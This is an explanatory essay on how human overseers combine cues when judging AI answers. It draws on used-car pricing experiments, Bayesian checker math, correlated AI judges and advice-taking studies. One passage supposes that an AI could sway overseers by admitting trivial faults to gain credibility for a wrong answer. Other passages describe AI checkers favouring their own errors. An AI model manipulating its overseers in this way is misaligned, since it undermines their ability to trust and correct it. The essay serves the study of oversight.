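Simple averaging failed in one respect in both 1976 experiments. When the book price was $650 and the friend said $300, the students gave lower values than the model predicted, as if they imagined the friend had found a serious defect. In the second experiment, an unfavourable adjective reduced the effect of the other adjective. Birnbaum had found the same pattern in 1974 and shown that uneven use of the rating scale could not explain it.

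One way to repair the model is to give low values more weight wherever they appear. Another is configural weighting, where a cue's weight depends on how its value ranks among the other cues shown. A $400 estimate then gets more weight when shown with a $600 estimate, because it is the lower of the two, than when shown with a $300 estimate.

The simplest version adds one term to the ordinary weighted average:

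J = weighted average + ω × (highest scale value − lowest scale value)

If ω is negative, relative weight equal to the size of ω moves from the highest cue to the lowest. Suppose a rater's initial impression of an answer is 50, with 20% of the weight. A confident tone has a value of 90 and a failed check has a value of 30, each with 40% of the weight. The ordinary weighted average is 58. If ω is −0.15, the judgment drops by 0.15 times the 60-point gap between the two cues, or 9 points, to 49. This is the same as giving the failed check 55% of the weight and the confident tone 25%.

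In *Multiattribute judgment*, Birnbaum (2021) estimated this shift from judgments of hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. In late 2020, before the United States had authorised a vaccine, 104 students judged how likely they would be to accept vaccines that varied in price, side effects and effectiveness. Some descriptions left out one or two of these attributes. The results contradicted both adding and averaging with fixed weights. The best-fitting ω was −0.21, so effectiveness had 59% of the relative weight when it was a vaccine's worst attribute, 38% when it was in the middle and 17% when it was the best.

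Low values might count for more because they are more informative. Cruel people are nearly all dislikeable, while intelligent people vary more in how likeable they are. In the experiment by Mellers and colleagues, very unfavourable adjectives varied less in likeableness than very favourable ones, with estimated standard deviations of 0.71 and 1.09. If people weight each adjective by the inverse of its standard deviation, the unfavourable one counts about one and a half times as much. Another explanation is that trusting a malicious person may be worse than avoiding a kind one, so people lean towards the lower value. Mellers and colleagues think both explanations may be partly right.

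Good news can sometimes be more informative than bad news, however. Mellers and colleagues discuss earlier research on judgments of ability, in which a good performance can reveal more than a bad one because even a capable person may perform badly when tired or unmotivated. Similarly, when people judge an AI system instead of a single answer, one correct solution to a very hard problem may convince them that the system is capable, despite several failures. A failed check may matter more when they judge a single answer. We can't tell from the experiments on cars and adjectives whether overseers make this distinction.

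### Expertise and bias

The friends in the 1976 experiment had no reason to mislead anyone, but a rater who reads an AI's comments on its own work may think the AI is knowledgeable and also expect it to be too favourable. *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) separates these two parts of credibility. It defines expertise as how closely a source's reports seem to track the truth, and bias as how far they seem to lie above or below it on average. A used-car dealer with expertise and a strong bias may rank cars correctly but overestimate the value of every one.

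In the first four of their five experiments, 121 students judged cars from the same kinds of information as before, but the inspector could be a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or someone independent. They were told that the buyer's friend might emphasise the car's faults and that the seller's friend might emphasise its good points.

The students could have allowed for bias in three ways. They might have worked out a price without considering bias and then corrected it by a fixed amount, regardless of the source's expertise. They might have averaged the friendship with the other information, in which case bias would matter less for experts, because an expert's estimate would get more weight and leave less for the friendship. Or they might have corrected the source's estimate for bias before averaging, in which case bias would matter more for experts, because the corrected estimate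 would get more weight.

The results supported the idea that people correct an estimate for the source's bias before averaging it with other information. A source's bias made a larger difference when that source was more expert, and a smaller difference when another source was more expert. Of the 70 students who judged fair prices, only two showed the overall pattern expected from averaging in the friendship as a separate cue. The best-fitting weights and scale values for these judgments were as follows, with the weight of the book price set at 1.

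| | Friend of buyer | Independent | Friend of seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, low expertise | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Weight, medium expertise | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Weight, high expertise | 2.63 | 4.33 | 2.77 |
| Scale value of a $500 estimate | 538 | 502 | 459 |

The students treated a $500 estimate from the seller's friend as if it were $459, which is $43 less than the value they gave the same estimate from an independent source. This deduction affected the final judgment more when the friend had more expertise. When combined with a book price, an expert friend's estimate has 72% of the weight, so the deduction lowers the judgment by about $31. The estimate of a friend with little expertise has 44% of the weight, so the deduction lowers the judgment by about $19.

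The source's bias also had less effect when the students had other information. It changed their fair-price judgments by an average of $76.60 when they saw only one person's estimate, and by $46.60 when they also saw the book price.

The table shows that expertise had by far the larger effect on weight, but bias affected it too. A biased expert had only about 60% of the weight of an independent one. When the students suspected an expert's motives, they apparently corrected the estimate and also relied on it less. Because of this lower weight, the book price influenced them more when the expert was biased than when the expert was independent.

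*Bayesian Inference and Human Inference* gives a more exact version of the distinction for a witness who can say only "blue" or "green". The witness's weight depends on the difference between how often the witness says "blue" when the cab is blue and how often when it is green. Bias depends on the sum of those two rates, which is high for a witness who says "blue" too readily. For example, one automated checker might pass 95% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones, while another passes 60% and 40%. Both differences are 20 percentage points, so the checkers would have the same weight in this model. But the first passes answers more readily, so its verdicts should have lower scale values, meaning that a pass from it is less reassuring and a failure more worrying.

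### The buyer's and the seller's point of view

The person judging can also be biased. Birnbaum and Stegner asked some students for the highest price a buyer should pay, some for the lowest price a seller should accept, and others for a fair price. In the fifth experiment, 60 students judged the same cars from all three points of view.

The students gave extra weight to the lower of two estimates when they took the buyer's side, and to the higher one when they took the seller's side. Of the 60 students, 58 showed the expected pattern as buyers and 40 showed it as sellers. Even their fair-price judgments leaned towards the lower estimate, perhaps because students usually buy used cars and rarely sell them.

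For buyers, a less credible source could limit the influence of a more credible one. When someone with very little expertise valued a car at $300, the average judgment was no higher than $550, even when a very expert source valued the car at $650.

This experiment also exposed a flaw in the simple formula with ω. When the expert said $300 and the inexpert source said $650, the formula predicted that buyers would pay $292, but their average was $342. The higher estimate started with only 9% of the relative weight, and the formula subtracted 19 percentage points, which made its weight negative. Birnbaum and Stegner corrected this by transferring a proportion of an estimate's weight instead of a fixed amount. In the revised model, buyers move 38.5% of the higher estimate's weight to the lower one. People judging a fair price move 15.5% in the same direction, and sellers move 13% of the lower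 estimate's weight to the higher one. This model fitted the judgments better than one that gave every price its own weight, even though that alternative had far more adjustable parameters.

Taking a side also changed how much the students adjusted for other people's bias. They deducted about $34 from an estimate by the seller's friend when they took the buyer's side or judged a fair price, but only $15 when they took the seller's side. People who work for an AI company might similarly discount their own model's favourable reports about its work too little, though Birnbaum and Stegner studied only students asked to imagine a role.

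The gap between buying and selling prices later became known as the endowment effect. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the idea that giving something up hurts more than gaining it pleases. Birnbaum (2017), in *Empirical evaluation of third-generation prospect theory*, argues that configural weighting explains the gap better. One theory that relies on loss aversion predicts that the buying and selling prices of a gamble with two equally likely prizes should add up to the sum of the prizes. For prizes of $60 and $48, the median buying price was $50 and the median selling price was $54, a total of $104, which is close to the predicted $108. For prizes of $96 and $12, which also sum to $108, the median prices were $25 and $50, a total of only $75. The total should fall as the prizes get further apart if buyers overweight the lower prize more than sellers overweight the higher one.

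That result counts against only one theory of loss aversion, and Birnbaum is defending his own model. But a simple markup by sellers doesn't explain the point-of-view effect either. Birnbaum, Coffey and colleagues (1992), in *Utility Measurement*, found that the rank order of lotteries changed with the point of view. If sellers only added a fixed amount or percentage to every price, the order would stay the same.

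An overseer deciding whether to rely on an AI answer is probably more like a buyer than a seller, a comparison Birnbaum also makes for people deciding whether to accept a vaccine. If the comparison holds for AI answers, one bad sign could limit the overseer's confidence even when it comes from a source with little credibility and the other signs are good.

### An AI's praise and a neutral checker

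The following example applies the distinction between expertise and bias to an AI answer. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. A rater has an initial impression of 50 with a weight of 1. The AI adds a note that its answer is thorough and accurate. From a neutral source, such a note would have a scale value of 90, but the rater expects an AI to be too generous about its own work and treats the note as a 70. The rater also thinks the AI knows the subject well and gives the note a weight of 3. A simple automated checker, which the rater considers neutral but not very capable, gives a verdict with a value of 40 and a weight of 1. The judgment is

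(1 × 50 + 3 × 70 + 1 × 40) / 5 = 60.

When the AI seems expert, correcting for suspected bias lowers the judgment by 12 points, from 72 to 60. If the rater thought the AI knew little and gave its note a weight of 1, the same correction would lower the judgment by only 6.7 points, from 60 to 53.3.

Even after the correction for bias, the AI's praise for its own answer raises the judgment to 60, from the 45 it would be with the checker's verdict alone. The checker has no bias to correct, but it has little influence because its weight is low. If the rater came to consider the checker as expert as the AI, and gave it a weight of 3, the judgment would fall to 54.3.

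A warning to raters could therefore work in two ways. "This AI often makes mistakes in chemistry" should mainly reduce the weight of the AI's praise, which leaves more weight for the checker. "This AI tends to overrate its own answers" should mainly lower the value of the praise. The second warning would shift less weight to the checker, although the used-car results suggest that people also give a biased expert somewhat less weight. A label that names an AI as the author might affect one or both parts of credibility.

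Bias also differs from dishonesty. A parent may sincerely overrate a child's piano playing. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) argue in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* that people perceive bias and untrustworthiness separately and that each affects persuasion differently. A rater could similarly believe that an AI's training makes it overrate its answers, but not suspect any attempt to deceive.

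People may correct for an AI's bias differently when it criticises its answer instead of praising it. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) describe research in which people expected sources to argue for their own interests. When a source did the opposite, they considered it more trustworthy and its message more valid. Birnbaum and Stegner found possible signs of the same effect. Students who took a buyer's or seller's point of view seemed to give extra weight to a low estimate from the seller's friend. The researchers called this evidence suggestive but "by no means conclusive". If overseers respond in the same way, an AI could influence them more by admitting a mistake than by praising its answer. A chatbot that often admitted trivial faults might then gain credibility for the rest of its answer, even if the rest was wrong.

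## What the best weighting would be

When students judged used cars, they gave an expert mechanic about three quarters of the weight and the price guide about a quarter. Whether that was sensible depends on how accurate the two sources were and on the task. Someone estimating a quantity, such as a price, should combine sources differently from someone deciding whether a statement is true.

### Estimating a quantity

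Suppose two AI graders score an essay from 0 to 100, and the aim is to predict the average score from a large panel of experts. Neither grader is too generous or too harsh on average. The better grader has a typical error of 10 points and the worse one 20, measured as standard deviations, and their errors are unrelated. If the better grader gets a weight of w and the worse one gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error (the square of its standard deviation) is

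w² × 10² + (1 − w)² × 20².

The best w makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives 200w − 800(1 − w) = 0, so w = 0.8. The combined score then has a typical error of 8.9 points, the square root of 80. Including the worse grader improves the result a little, because its errors sometimes cancel those of the better one.

*Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* (Steinhardt and Jagadeesan) derives the general rule of weighting each source in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. In the essay example, the weights are proportional to 1/100 and 1/400, or 4 to 1. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) reaches the same formula for a person who combines their own estimate with an advisor's. It also shows that an equal average beats the better source alone only if the worse source's variance is less than three times the better source's.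 In the essay example it is four times as large, so equal weights give a typical error of 11.2 points, which is worse than using the better grader alone.

This rule has the same form as relative-weight averaging, but the weights depend on each estimate's accuracy, not on the rater's beliefs. An initial impression belongs in the average too. If expert scores for such essays average 65 with a standard deviation of 20, then 65 is a third estimate, and the weights are 4, 1 and 1.

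In Birnbaum's card task, by contrast, adding was correct because the two hints were unrelated. The graders' errors are also unrelated, but their scores are correlated because both depend on the essay's quality. Adding the scores would count that quality twice.

### When sources share errors

Now suppose the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both are too impressed by long words. The variance gains a third term, 2w(1 − w) × 0.5 × 10 × 20, and the best weight for the better grader becomes

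w = (20² − 100) / (10² + 20² − 2 × 100) = 300 / 300 = 1,

where 100 is the covariance, 0.5 × 10 × 20. The worse grader should get no weight at all.

With these numbers, the worse grader's score amounts to the better grader's score plus random error. When the better grader is 5 points too high, the worse one is also 5 points too high on average. This happens when the correlation between their errors equals the ratio of their typical errors, here 10/20. Above that correlation, the best weight for the worse grader is negative. At 0.8, the better grader gets a weight of 1.33 and the worse one −0.33. The negative weight makes sense because if the worse grader's score is far above the better one's, both are probably too high. Few overseers will know the correlation well enough to use a negative weight safely.

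| Weight of the better grader | Typical error, unrelated errors | Typical error, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.6 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.7 | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10.1 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Because errors are rarely independent in practice, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan lean towards a less extreme rule that weights sources by 1 divided by the standard deviation. In the essay example, this gives the better grader two thirds of the weight. They aren't sure this rule is right, and note that shared errors can also mean the more accurate source should get even more weight, as they do here.

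An AI checker may share errors with the AI it checks, especially if they are the same model or closely related. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had open models from several families solve problems and judge solutions, including their own. Models that were better at solving problems tended to accept a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Checking improved accuracy most when the checker came from a different family and least when a model checked itself.

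Shared blind spots may be only part of the reason. Some of the newer models already checked their work while solving, which left less for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from one family, Qwen3, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. But *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model wrote each answer. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own.

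A checker built on the same model as a chatbot may misread a source in the same way the chatbot did and pass the wrong answer. A pass from such a checker is therefore weaker evidence than the checker's general accuracy would suggest.

### Deciding whether an answer is correct

A factual answer such as "1869" is either right or wrong, so the overseer has to judge the probability that it is right. Bayes' theorem gives the correct method, which is to start with the odds that the answer is right and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each independent piece of evidence. This ratio is how many times as often the evidence appears with right answers as with wrong ones.

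A checker that is right 80% of the time, for right and wrong answers alike, passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 80/20 = 4. Starting from even odds, one pass makes the odds that the answer is right 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second, independent checker of the same accuracy also passes the answer, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. A pass from an independent checker that is right 60% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 60/40 = 1.5, so combining it with one pass from an 80% checker raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, or 86%.

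| Verdicts, starting from even odds | Multiplying the odds | Averaging equally |
|---|---|---|
| 80% checker passes | 80% | 80% |
| Two 80% checkers pass | 94% | 80% |
| 80% and 60% checkers pass | 86% | 70% |
| 80% checker passes, coin flip "passes" | 80% | 65% |
| 80% checker passes, 60% checker fails it | 73% | 60% |

No weighting can make the average correct in the third row, because any average of 80 and 60 lies between them and the correct figure is higher than both.

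The additive rule works here if the scale is the logarithm of the odds, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. On that scale, a pass from the 80% checker adds 1.39 and a pass from the 60% checker adds 0.41, so the better checker should count about 3.4 times as much. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) cite extensive evidence that people tend to add or average even where probability theory requires them to multiply.

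Averaging suits estimates because each estimate is a guess at the same number. If two graders both score an essay at 80, the essay is probably worth about 80. But two independent checkers that each justify 80% confidence in an answer can together justify more than 80%, because both would have had to miss the error if the answer were wrong. If they have the same evidence, the average can be right. For example, two people who read the same web page and are each 80% sure have only one page of evidence between them. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, make a related distinction. They predicted that the average of independent judges' probabilities would be good at separating true statements from false ones, even if the percentages themselves were inaccurate.

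Averaging may also do little harm when a company only wants to rank answers that all have the same number of cues, because adding the cues would give the same order.

### Passes and failures as evidence

A checker's passes and failures can differ greatly in reliability, which a single accuracy figure does not show. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports an AI checker that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is right by about 2.5 (83.8/33.6), while a failure multiplies the odds that it is wrong by about 4.1 (66.4/16.2). Starting from even odds, a pass justifies 71% confidence that the solution is right, and a failure justifies 80% confidence that it is wrong.

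Another checker in the same review accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. An answer it accepts has a 97% chance of being right, and one it rejects still has a 29% chance. People often give bad signs more weight than good ones, which would suit the checker that accepts too many wrong answers but not this one, which rejects too many correct ones. The 2.0% figure came from artificially corrupted answers and may be too low for real mistakes.

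The starting odds matter as well. If an AI is right 90% of the time on a type of problem, its answers start with 9 to 1 odds of being right. If the checker with the 33.6% error rate fails an answer, those odds drop to about 2.2 to 1, so the answer still has a 69% chance of being right. An overseer who rejected every failed answer would throw away more correct answers than wrong ones, assuming the checker's error rates stayed the same. That might still be worthwhile if a wrong answer could do serious harm.

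### What agreement is worth

Multiplying the odds quickly produces high probabilities, but they are correct only if the errors are independent. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how correlated errors change the result. In one example, half of all answers are right, and each check passes every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. An answer that passes one check has a 76.9% chance of being right. After five passes, the chance is 99.8% if the checks are independent, but 95.3% if their verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3. After ten passes, the figures are 99.9994% and 98.2%.

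The gap grows because the first check removes the obvious errors, and the wrong answers that remain are the ones most likely to pass the next check too. If one in five wrong answers passes every check of a given kind, no number of passes can raise confidence above 83% in this example. These figures come from a simple model, which assumes that a given wrong answer is equally likely to pass each repeated check.

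Experiments with AI judges have found strong correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the equivalent number of independent votes:

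9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel was barely more accurate than its best member, at 72.0% against 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member was more accurate than the panel.

Stronger models don't necessarily solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three companies' models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Pairs of leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as pairs from the same company, so an overseer shouldn't treat a checker as independent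 just because another company made it. Lu and colleagues did find a benefit from checking across families, but they compared different models on different tasks, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The leading models had much less in common with weaker open models, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet this mixed panel chose correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies, so an independent source still has to be accurate enough to be worth including.

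### Dilution as an error

With independent evidence, a weak pass should raise confidence slightly and an irrelevant fact should leave it unchanged. If people average the evidence instead, both can lower their confidence. The psychologist Lola Lopes tested this in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* with 80 students, who played machinists deciding whether a milling machine needed maintenance. In the second of two experiments, a faulty machine made either 75% of its parts slightly too large or 75% slightly too small. The students saw a sample of ten parts and rated which fault was more likely, then saw a second sample from the same machine and revised their rating.

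If the first sample has seven large parts and three small ones, the odds that the machine is making its parts too large are 81 to 1. A second sample with six large parts and four small ones multiplies these odds by nine. But students who saw only the first kind of sample gave an average rating of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those who saw only the second kind gave 0.67. Someone who averages the two ratings would therefore lower their rating after the second sample.

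Most of the students' revisions went that way. They revised in the correct direction only 25% of the time when weaker support followed stronger, compared with 92% when stronger support followed weaker. The first experiment, in which the alternative was a properly working machine, gave similar results.

People made a different mistake when the samples conflicted. If the first sample has one large part and nine small ones, and the second has eight large and two small, the probability that the machine makes its parts too large should be 0.1. People's average rating was 0.59, above the midpoint when it should have been well below. When they saw the same samples in the opposite order, the average was 0.28.

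Even neutral evidence can weaken a belief. If one bag holds 70 red chips and 30 blue ones, and another holds the reverse, drawing one chip of each colour doesn't favour either bag. Lopes cites experiments by Shanteau (1975) and by Troutman and Shanteau (1977) in which such neutral information moved people's judgments back towards the middle.

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) found the same effect with descriptions of people. Participants made confident predictions about a student's grades when they knew only that the student studied 3 or 31 hours a week, but more moderate predictions when they also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants the student kept (described in Tetlock and Boettger, 1989, *Accountability*).

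Tetlock and Boettger then tested whether having to justify a prediction would help. They gave 160 undergraduates similar descriptions, with irrelevant facts that at least 80% of a separate group had considered useless for the prediction. The irrelevant facts diluted predictions more among students who expected to explain their judgments. These students also responded more to additional relevant facts, so they seem to have used more of all the information without getting better at telling which of it was useful. Asking people to justify their ratings of AI answers could have the same drawback, although the experiment didn't involve AI answers.

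Psychologists disagree about why dilution happens. Nisbett and colleagues thought people judge by resemblance, and that a student who studies 3 hours a week, plays tennis and keeps plants no longer resembles the typical failing student. Peters and Rothbart conclude in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that the effect depends on how typical the extra facts are. A fact that fits the stereotype could even make a prediction more extreme. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to people's habit in conversation of assuming that whatever they are told is relevant. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* questions whether people combine the evidence badly at all.

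Some apparent dilution could therefore be sensible. Suppose a chatbot gives a famous date in the history of the Suez Canal and cites only an old forum post. The post alone is weak support for the answer, but a rater might reasonably expect better sources for such a famous date and take their absence as a sign that something is wrong. To show that the rater has made a mistake, an experimenter would have to rule out this inference, for example by telling raters that the software picked one source at random.

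There are also ways to reduce dilution. Eilifsen et al. (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, found less dilution when auditors judged fraud risk in frequencies instead of probabilities. Another approach uses people's tendency to average. In a 1977 experiment that Lopes describes, one group rated its average certainty across several samples and another rated its total certainty. The researchers converted both sets of ratings into odds, and those based on average certainty were closer to the correct odds, though slightly too extreme. An interface could similarly have overseers rate how strong the evidence is on average and leave the multiplication to a computer.

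### When rough weights are good enough

Few overseers know the variance of a source's errors, let alone how errors correlate across sources. When the errors are unrelated, this often matters little. In the essay example, the best weight for the better grader is 0.8, which gives a typical error of 8.9 points, but any weight from 0.7 to 0.9 gives at most 9.2. Even a weight of 0.6 does no worse than using the better grader alone.

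Bednarik and Schultze studied how badly a person can misjudge the difference in accuracy between two sources before unequal weights stop being worthwhile. If one source's typical error is 50% larger than the other's, weights based on the person's estimate still beat equal ones when that person over- or underestimates the difference by 50%. A larger true difference leaves more room for misjudgment. Equal weights are better when the sources are about equally accurate or when the person can't tell which is better. Choosing a single source is riskier, because a person who picks the wrong one gets no benefit from the other. These results are mathematical and assume unbiased estimates with independent errors. In practice, people often give advice less weight than its accuracy warrants.

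The case for equal weights becomes stronger as the number of sources grows. Weighting two sources requires estimating only one ratio, but weighting ten requires estimating nine, and the mistakes accumulate. Bednarik and Schultze cite research going back to Robyn Dawes in 1979 in which simple averages often beat weights chosen for each source. Work on AI judges also supports equal weighting. Hossain and colleagues built a program that used a small set of trusted examples to choose among several voting methods, and it chose a plain majority vote on all eight outside collections of factual claims. Kohli found that more sophisticated ways of combining the nine judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers.

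This defence applies to the weights, not to the choice between averaging and multiplying. Suppose an overseer can't tell the 80% checker from the 60% checker and treats both as 70% accurate. If both pass the answer, multiplying the odds gives 84%, close to the correct 86%, while averaging gives 70%. But if only the better checker passes it, the equally weighted verdicts cancel out and give 50% instead of the correct 73%. Knowing which source is better therefore helps more when the signals conflict than when they agree.

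Equal weights also fail when a cue has no validity, because it then counts as much as a good one. If all the sources are biased in the same direction, no set of ordinary weights will remove the bias. Equal weights can be especially misleading when several sources repeat the same evidence. Suppose three AI checkers, each 80% accurate, always make the same errors, and all three pass an answer. An equally accurate human reviewer, whose errors are independent of theirs, rejects it. The three passes count as only one, so the answer has a 50% chance of being right. An overseer who multiplied the odds as if all four verdicts were independent would be 94% sure the answer was right. A plain average of the four gives 65%, which is still too high but closer to 50%.

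## How people weigh a machine's advice against their own judgment

An overseer's own view of an answer is another cue to weigh against the rest. Psychologists use the judge–advisor system to study how much people let another opinion change their own. In these experiments, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then makes a final one. The early experiments, which used human advisers before later ones introduced machines, usually had questions with numerical answers, such as a date or a price.

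### Weight of advice

The usual measure is weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment described in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024), people estimated when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose someone first says 1859, hears 1869 from an adviser and settles on 1862. They have moved 3 of the 10 years towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if they had kept 1859 and 1 if they had switched to 1869. Love and colleagues report that averages of about 0.3 are typical, mostly for advice from other people. On average, people seem to give their own estimate more than twice as much weight as the adviser's.

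If a person averages their first estimate with the advice, the weight of advice equals the advice's share of the total weight, w_advice / (w_own + w_advice). The formula has no separate term for the initial impression because the first estimate already includes it.

A low value can mean that someone distrusts the adviser or that they trust themselves a great deal, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. It also ignores any correction the person makes for bias in the advice. Suppose a rater scores an answer at 40 and an AI reviewer scores it at 80, but the rater expects the AI to be 10 points too generous. If the rater lowers the AI's score to 70 and averages it with their own 40, they end at 55. The formula gives 15/40, or 0.375, although the rater gave the corrected advice a weight of 0.5.

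Small revisions produce extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, someone who changes their estimate from 1868 to 1866 after receiving advice of 1869 has a weight of advice of −2. Many researchers therefore count values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1, which can also distort the results.

Asking people for a first estimate may itself make them less willing to take advice. In *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. They followed the AI less when they saw its advice only after making a decision that it contradicted. This protected them from some wrong advice but also led them to reject more of the correct advice. Overseers often see an answer and all its signals at once, so they may give a machine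 more weight than judge–advisor experiments suggest.

### The same average from different behaviour

People can give advice an average weight of 0.3 even if nobody uses that weight on any trial. For example, a person who keeps their first answer on 70% of trials and fully adopts the advice on the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3 but never combines the two. Soll and Larrick pointed out this problem in 2009. According to Love and colleagues, Soll and Larrick's data had peaks at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests that people sometimes kept their answer, sometimes adopted the advice and sometimes compromised.

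Moving partway toward the advice every time can lead to different decisions than adopting it fully some of the time. Suppose a rater correctly scores an answer at 80, a faulty AI reviewer scores it at 20, and the rater accepts any answer above 50. Someone who always moves 30% of the way ends at 62 and still accepts the answer. Someone who adopts the advice on 30% of trials ends at 20 on those trials and rejects a good answer. If the rater had wrongly given the 20 and the AI had correctly given the 80, the first person would end at 38 and always reject the good answer, while the second would accept it on 30% of trials.

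How much people compromise may also depend on how surprising the advice is. Advice far from their first estimate could make them doubt themselves and move a larger share of the way toward it, or doubt the adviser and move a smaller share. Earlier experiments had conflicting results. Yaniv (2004) found that people gave more weight to nearby advice, Mesbah and colleagues (2021) found more weight on distant advice, and Logg and colleagues (2019) found no difference. All three studies analyzed their participants together, so each result could come from a mixture of people who reacted in different ways.

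### Fitting one person at a time

Love and colleagues avoided pooling by having each person make the same kind of judgment many times. About half of their 89 participants were first-year students in Australia, and the rest were recruited online. Participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange pixels in a rectangle, saw a recommendation on a second scale, gave a final estimate, and were then shown the correct answer. The true proportions ranged from 40% to 60%. The first five of the 110 trials were practice, and about a fifth of the rest had no recommendation.

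The researchers didn't say where the recommendations came from, though participants probably assumed that the computer produced them. A program, not a real AI, picked each recommendation at random from numbers close to the right answer. These were within 1.5 percentage points of it at first, within 10 points for 20 trials in the middle of the experiment, and then accurate again.

The table gives average errors in percentage points. The best weights in the last column come from weighting each source by 1 divided by its variance, assuming people's own errors were roughly bell-shaped and unrelated to the bot's.

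| Phase | Error of first estimate | Error of bot | Error of final estimate | Weight of advice | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate bot | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 | about 0.95 |
| Inaccurate bot | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 | about 0.3 |
| Accurate bot again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 | about 0.95 |

People gave the bot's advice almost exactly the right weight when it was inaccurate, but far too little when it was accurate, even though they saw after every trial that the accurate bot was nearly always closer than they were. Copying its recommendations then could have halved their final error. Their reliance on the bot also never fully recovered after the period when it performed badly. Their own first estimates had improved slightly by the last phase, which could justify relying on the bot a little less, but their final estimates were worse than in the first phase.

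However, people still gave considerable weight to the bot's first strange recommendation. The average weight was 0.59 on the last trial before the bot became inaccurate and 0.50 on the next trial, before anyone had seen feedback on a bad recommendation.

To find out how individuals used the advice, Love and colleagues fitted three models to each person's data. In the first, the person always moves the same share of the distance to the advice, as in simple averaging. In the second, the person's movement grows with the square of the distance, as it would if distant advice made people doubt themselves. In the third, it grows with the square root, as it would if distant advice made them doubt the bot. Suppose someone moves 1 point when the advice is 4 points away. When it is 8 points away, they would move 2 points under simple averaging, 4 if they doubt themselves and 1.4 if they doubt the bot.

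| Best model | Before the bad spell | After it | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 63 people | 50 | 36 |
| Doubting oneself | 16 | 22 | 4 |
| Doubting the bot | 10 | 17 | 0 |

Simple averaging was the best model for 77 of the 89 people in at least one of the two phases. Only 40 people had the same best model in both phases. Some may have changed strategy, but the researchers also suspect that many hadn't settled on one by the time the fitting began. Phases with more trials gave clearer results, which also favoured averaging.

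This is good evidence that most people didn't treat distant advice differently, but weaker evidence against the mixture that Soll and Larrick described. The averaging model only requires a straight line, so it also fits someone who always keeps their answer or always adopts the advice. If someone switches between the two, the best line through their data lies between those extremes. Love and colleagues didn't fit a separate model of this switching.

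The researchers also examined the individual weights, where a value of 0 or 1 means that a person used only one of the two estimates, their own or the advice. At first the weights peaked at 0 and 1, as they had in Soll and Larrick's study, but the peaks almost disappeared when the researchers stopped moving values outside the range to its ends. About 26% of the responses lay outside the range, compared with 4.6% in Soll and Larrick's study, so the peaks in that study were probably real. Participants in the newer experiment answered by moving a mouse along a scale, and an imprecise click can put a final estimate slightly outside the range. This imprecision would also blur a genuine peak at 0 or 1.

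Each finding may be right for its own task. Soll and Larrick's participants answered varied questions without feedback, which could have encouraged them to choose between answers. Love and colleagues' participants made one kind of judgment about a hundred times and saw the result each time. Overseers usually judge varied answers and often never learn whether they were right, so their work is closer to Soll and Larrick's experiment in this respect.

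### Whether to use advice, then how much

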